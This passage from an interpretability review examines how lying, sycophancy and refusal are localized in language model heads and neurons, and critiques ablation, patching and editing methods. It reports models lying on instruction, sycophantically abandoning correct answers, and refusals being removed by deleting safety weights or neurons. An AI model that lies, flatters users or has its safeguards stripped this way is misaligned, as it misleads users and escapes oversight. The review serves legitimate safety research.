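Two studies from 2023 tried to change a model's answers as well as detect truth in its internal activity. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues trained a probe on the output of every attention head and chose the heads whose probes best separated true from false answers. They then shifted the outputs of those heads in the direction associated with truth while the model wrote. This raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

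This is evidence that the heads are sufficient to improve answers, but it isn't evidence that truthful answers require them. Because the test was TruthfulQA, we also can't tell how many of the original false answers were dishonest rather than mistaken.

*Localizing Lying in Llama*, by Campbell, Ren and Guo, came closer to testing honesty. They told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie, then used probes and activation patching to narrow the source of the lying to five layers. When they changed the activity of 46 attention heads in those layers, fewer than 1% of the model's total, the model answered honestly despite the instruction, so it must have had the right answers available.

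This is good evidence that the heads matter for lying on instruction, but they may only pass on the instruction to lie from earlier in the prompt. In that case, changing them would stop the instruction from reaching later layers. A model that misleads users for some other reason might not rely on these heads.

### Which parts matter for sycophancy?

For sycophancy, as for refusal, an easily read signal doesn't always identify the parts that affect behaviour. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to look for components whose activity predicts that a model will switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. It then steered the model along the probes' directions to test whether those directions affect its behaviour. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested heads by removing them. Its measures of attention had missed the head most specific to sycophancy, while two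 heads expected to matter had almost no effect when removed.

*Gotta Catch them all* also compared three modes of sycophancy and found that only one had its own attention heads. The two most influential heads in one important layer served all three modes. Removing heads may therefore eliminate one kind of sycophancy and leave the others in place, or it may affect several at once.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used a probe for sycophancy to select about 3% of neurons in two models, and retrained only those. By the study's own measure, the selected neurons accounted for just 20% of the total signal. Retraining a neuron can show that changing it can help, but not that the original behaviour depended on it.

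Liu and colleagues found that 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B control how it words refusals, and they used the same method to look for sycophancy. They compared prompts containing a wrong premise with prompts containing a correct one, and measured the model's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes" as the first word. Removing the top 50 neurons changed this gap by 80%. These neurons were spread across the last 16 of the model's 36 layers, while the refusal neurons were in the last seven.

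A wrong premise differs from a correct one in two ways. It is false, and agreeing with it would mean giving in to the user. Liu and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of comparison. Each identified 30 to 35 of the original 50 neurons, which suggests that the neurons respond both to false claims and to pressure to agree.

The intact Qwen3.5-2B gave up its answer under pressure on 11 of 30 questions (36.7%) over several turns of conversation. After Liu and colleagues removed 20 neurons, it kept its answer on all 30. The change is too large to put down to chance, but with only 30 questions, the true rate after removal could be as high as about 10%. The effect was proportionally weaker in a model with 4 billion weights, where removing 50 neurons lowered the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

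Removing 10 neurons from the 2B model had the serious side effect of stopping it from correcting false premises in users' questions. On 200 such questions, its correction rate fell from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the activity of those neurons instead raised the rate to 88%.

So these neurons do more than produce sycophancy. Liu and colleagues describe them as a circuit for second-guessing. In the first test, the neurons help to overturn the model's own correct answer, and in the second they help to overturn a user's false claim. Without them, the model seems more likely to leave earlier statements in the conversation unchallenged. A study that measured only the first behaviour would have reported that the model had become more honest, and missed that it had stopped telling users they were wrong.

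Liu and colleagues also tried to remove factual recall from Qwen3-4B. Removing the 50 top-ranked neurons had no effect, and removing 200 changed at most one answer out of 16. Orgad and colleagues did lower factual accuracy, by pruning weights chosen from across the network. The facts evidently don't depend on the few late neurons that most affect the first word of an answer, so a model could lose its tendency to correct people and still have the facts it needs to do so.

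### How this compares with the evidence on refusal

The evidence that a small, separable part of a model controls the behaviour is weaker for honesty than for refusal. Researchers have tested whether such a part is necessary and sufficient for refusal in many models, sometimes with matched random controls. The targeted experiments on honesty cover fewer models and rather different behaviours.

Honesty is also harder to test than refusal. A refusal is visible in the reply, but a false answer could come from dishonesty, missing knowledge, an instruction or general damage to the model. There may also be no single mechanism behind honesty. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sycophancy as a broad weakening of independent evaluation across the network, whereas failures to refuse looked more like a shift towards carrying out a procedure. That contrast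 comes mainly from Gemma-2-2B, a small model, so it may not hold more widely.

A better experiment would measure knowledge and honesty on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when asked neutrally, but only 40 when the user insists on a wrong answer. If removing some neurons changes these scores to 88 and 85, the model has kept its knowledge and gives in to the user much less often. If the scores change to 45 and 45, the gap has closed only because the model knows less. The researchers would then need to check that the model still corrects false premises and changes its answer when the user is right, because a model that never changes an answer would also pass the first test.

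## When does removing a part give the wrong location?

A removal experiment can miss a part that refusals rely on if something else makes up for the loss. It can also single out a part that has no special connection with refusal.

### When other parts make up for the loss

Suppose a model refuses whenever the evidence for refusing reaches 1, and two attention heads, A and B, each supply 1 unit of evidence on a harmful request. Removing either head leaves 1 unit, so the model still refuses. Removing both leaves none, so the model stops refusing. An experiment that removed one head at a time would score A and B at zero, the same as a head that does nothing.

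Activation patching would find both heads. If a harmless request supplies no evidence for refusing, copying in either head's output from the harmful request adds 1 unit, which is enough for a refusal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a model's answer can change when any one part is patched, yet stay the same when any one part is removed. A patch's effect depends on how much the part's output differs between two prompts, while a removal's effect depends on the part's output on one prompt. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the two effects at the same places in a pretrained model. They differed by 0.22 to 0.85 in all five cases, on a scale where 1 is full recovery by patching.

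GPT-2-small contains real heads that behave like A and B. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's margin for the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

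To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example above, B's effect would grow once A was removed, and C's would not. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead started by removing three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

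*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of self-repair in a seven-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the lost contribution, so a layer that added 10 points to the score could appear to add only 3.

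An earlier theory attributed this repair to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but DeepMind had trained this model without it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same incomplete repair for single attention heads in models of several sizes and families.

Self-repair may not involve anything switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal in those neurons step by step, and measured how much 81 later parts contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

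contribution = a + bλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and -1 when it is reversed. With a = 1 and b = -3, a part contributes -2 in the intact model, 1 without the signal and 4 with the signal reversed. It seems to change from opposing the right answer to supporting it, but a and b never change. Of the 68 parts, 52 had a negative b.

The experiment covered one task and one word of output. If refusal works similarly, that could explain why some neurons in vision-language models were found only in later rounds of the search. Researchers would need to repeat the search either way, because a part's importance depends on what else they have removed.

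### Parts that everything needs

Removing something that a model needs to write fluent text will also remove its refusals. Comparing the result with the removal of random parts doesn't rule out this explanation for lost refusals. For most of the tasks that Li and Subramani studied, removing the task's own circuit did more damage than removing an equal number of random parts of the same types, but removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, which made up about 4% of the parts in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit.

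A better control for refusal would use the same method to find the parts behind a harmless behaviour that needs similar language, such as writing a note to politely decline an invitation. If removing those parts reduces refusals just as much, the original search probably found parts for declining politely, or for writing in general.

Ablation experiments still need random controls. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) took the 1% of units that responded most to grammatical agreement and replaced their values with an average, and performance fell by 7.9%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.8%, so about three quarters of the drop had little to do with which units the researchers chose.

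### What to put in the gap

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how replacing a part's output with zeros can make an irrelevant part look necessary. Zeros can lie outside the range that later layers normally receive, so they can disrupt later parts that do matter. The researchers had to keep more parts to preserve the model's performance when they used zeros than when they used averages.

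Mean ablation has a different weakness because it keeps whatever information the reference texts have in common, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. Resampled ablation, which inserts the part's output on another text, has the same weakness. Suppose a head always writes 5 along the refusal direction on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones. The table shows what each method does to the head's output on a harmful request.

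| Replacement | Value written | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | -5 |
| Mean over harmless requests | 1 | -4 |
| Mean over an equal mix | 3 | -2 |
| Mean over harmful requests | 5 | 0 |
| Resampled from an equal mix | 1 or 5 | -4 or 0 |

A researcher who replaced the head's output with its average over harmful requests alone would conclude that the head does nothing. Replacing the output with zero has a different problem, because the head never outputs zero.

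Zeroing can even strengthen a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Zero is well below 4, so later layers may respond as if the statement were extremely false. The model would get worse on true statements and more confident on false ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation avoids this on average but can still overshoot on pairs of statements where the neuron's two values are close.

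In practice, different ways of removing a part often give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered its score on arithmetic word problems by 41 points, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared zeros, averages and activations from a contrasting input in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. All three gave the same pattern, although the contrasting input lowered performance most because it pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

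How closely the results of zero and mean ablation match depends on the model, however. In the study of grammatical agreement, their effects had a correlation of at least 0.988 in most models, but only 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. Average activations were almost zero in the models where the two methods matched, but often not in GPT-2. Pruning single weights is less sensitive to the choice between zero and the average, since weights also average close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports nearly the same damage from replacing weights with zero as from replacing them with their overall average.

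### Changing a behaviour in the wrong place

Researchers often check a proposed location by editing the model there and seeing whether its behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this check on the Inference-Time Intervention experiment, which made Alpaca more truthful by steering 16 attention heads chosen with probes. With the original steering method, steering those heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

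But the steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, so the method may have worked badly at heads where the probes were inaccurate. Wang and Veitch therefore used preference training to find the best edit for any chosen set of heads. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the original ones, and both worked nearly as well as editing every attention layer. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five were just as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

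The result weakens claims based on steering or retraining more than those based on removal, because a trained edit can add information that the head never carried. But a random control can also mislead if the intervention works poorly at the random locations. In *HeadEdit* (2026), random subspaces of Qwen3-4B's final hidden state carried information about the model's behaviour, but editing along them had almost no effect.

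Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the tokens that named its subject, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They also rewrote each fact by editing a single MLP layer, and tested several layers separately.

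The effect of restoring a layer's activations was almost no help in predicting whether editing that layer would work. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the restoration effect and editing success was slightly negative (-0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures need some caution, because edits succeeded over 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But even in a version of the editing task that the researchers designed to resemble the restoration test, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the restoration results did.

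The two tests measure different things. A fact might depend on layer 17, but an edit at layer 6 can still override it by changing layer 17's input. Similarly, training could remove refusals even when researchers had frozen the top safety weights.

### When one direction does more than the whole layer

Patching a single direction can produce the expected behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs the third unit plus twice the second. The second unit is always 0, so the output equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output.

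Suppose the input is 1, so the units are (1, 0, 1), and we copy from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Copying only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. If we instead copy along the direction halfway between the first two units, the runs differ along it only because of the first unit, but the patch spreads that difference over both units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5, but only because the patch activated the second unit, which never varies in normal use.

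Makelov and colleagues found a likely case in GPT-2-small, again using sentences about Mary and John. Patching a trained direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) also proposed a test, which deletes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and checks whether the rest still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. By their calculation, the direction of the third unit in the tiny network keeps only 20% of its effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They don't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, both the third unit's direction and the misleading direction keep their full effect, so the test can't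 distinguish them in this network with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2-small changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They would treat a better-supported example as a discovery about the model's hidden structure, not an illusion.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a way to measure the problem but don't settle what to call it. They compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the model's whole state at the same place. The effects of directions at right angles approximately add up to the effect of the whole state, so if the whole state moves the output by 4 and one direction moves it by 12, everything else moves it back by about 8.

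In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way had three times the effect of the whole state just before the output. The usual training rewards a larger effect without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect from a trained direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

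This matters for the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent. Under simple conditions, a difference in means should have no excess effect, but a trained direction can have one. Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test chat models or the removal of directions, so we don't know how much the problem affects refusal.

### Why the sizes are hard to compare

"3% of weights" and "50 neurons" measure different things. The 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues removed from Qwen3-4B contain about 384,000 weights, or 0.01% of the model. Removing them mostly changed refusals into warnings, whereas Wei and colleagues ended most refusals by removing 2.4% of weights, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

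The size also depends on the scoring method, as Orgad and colleagues showed by removing refusals in two ways. Li and Subramani found an overlap of only 0.23 between the circuits that two scoring methods gave for the same task, compared with 0.56 between the circuits that a single method gave for different tasks. Changing the calibration data can also change which weights are selected, as the comparison of ten safety datasets showed.

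The choice of threshold and unit matters just as much. Using one scoring method, Li and Subramani found that heads and MLP blocks that recurred in at least half of the examples made up about 89% of a typical example's circuit, while those that recurred in every example made up about 39%. For MLP neurons, the share was practically zero once a neuron had to recur in 85% of examples.

Even a perfect search would measure how easily a behaviour breaks, not how many parts produce it. For example, if refusal needs all of 100 neurons, removing one ends it, but if any one of them is enough, researchers have to remove all 100.

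### What would support a claim of location

Suppose researchers claim that 60 neurons carry refusal in a certain model. A convincing experiment would include these steps:

1. Choose the neurons, the replacement value and the thresholds using one set of prompts, then test them on a different collection of harmful requests.
2. Remove 99 random sets of 60 neurons from the same layers. If the chosen set reduces refusals more than all 99, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Some controls should also match the chosen set in the general damage they do, and one should come from a search for an unrelated behaviour. For quantization, shuffled rounding errors can serve as the random control.
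3. Have people or a tested judge model read the replies and separate refusals, warnings, gibberish and usable harmful answers.
4. Measure utility with tasks that require writing, and check whether the model has started to refuse harmless requests.
5. Remove the neurons separately and together, then search again with all 60 disabled. Continue until a new search finds nothing that does better than the random controls.
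6. Copy the neurons' activations from harmful requests into harmless ones and see whether the model refuses. Compare the result with copying whole layers, so that an unusually large effect stands out.
7. Repeat the whole procedure in other models, including copies trained with different random seeds and different methods.

If the second search in step 5 finds more neurons, the original 60 may still be necessary for many refusals, but they are not the whole location. If copying the original 60 in step 6 has no effect, they may only pass on a decision that depends on other parts of the model, or put it into words.
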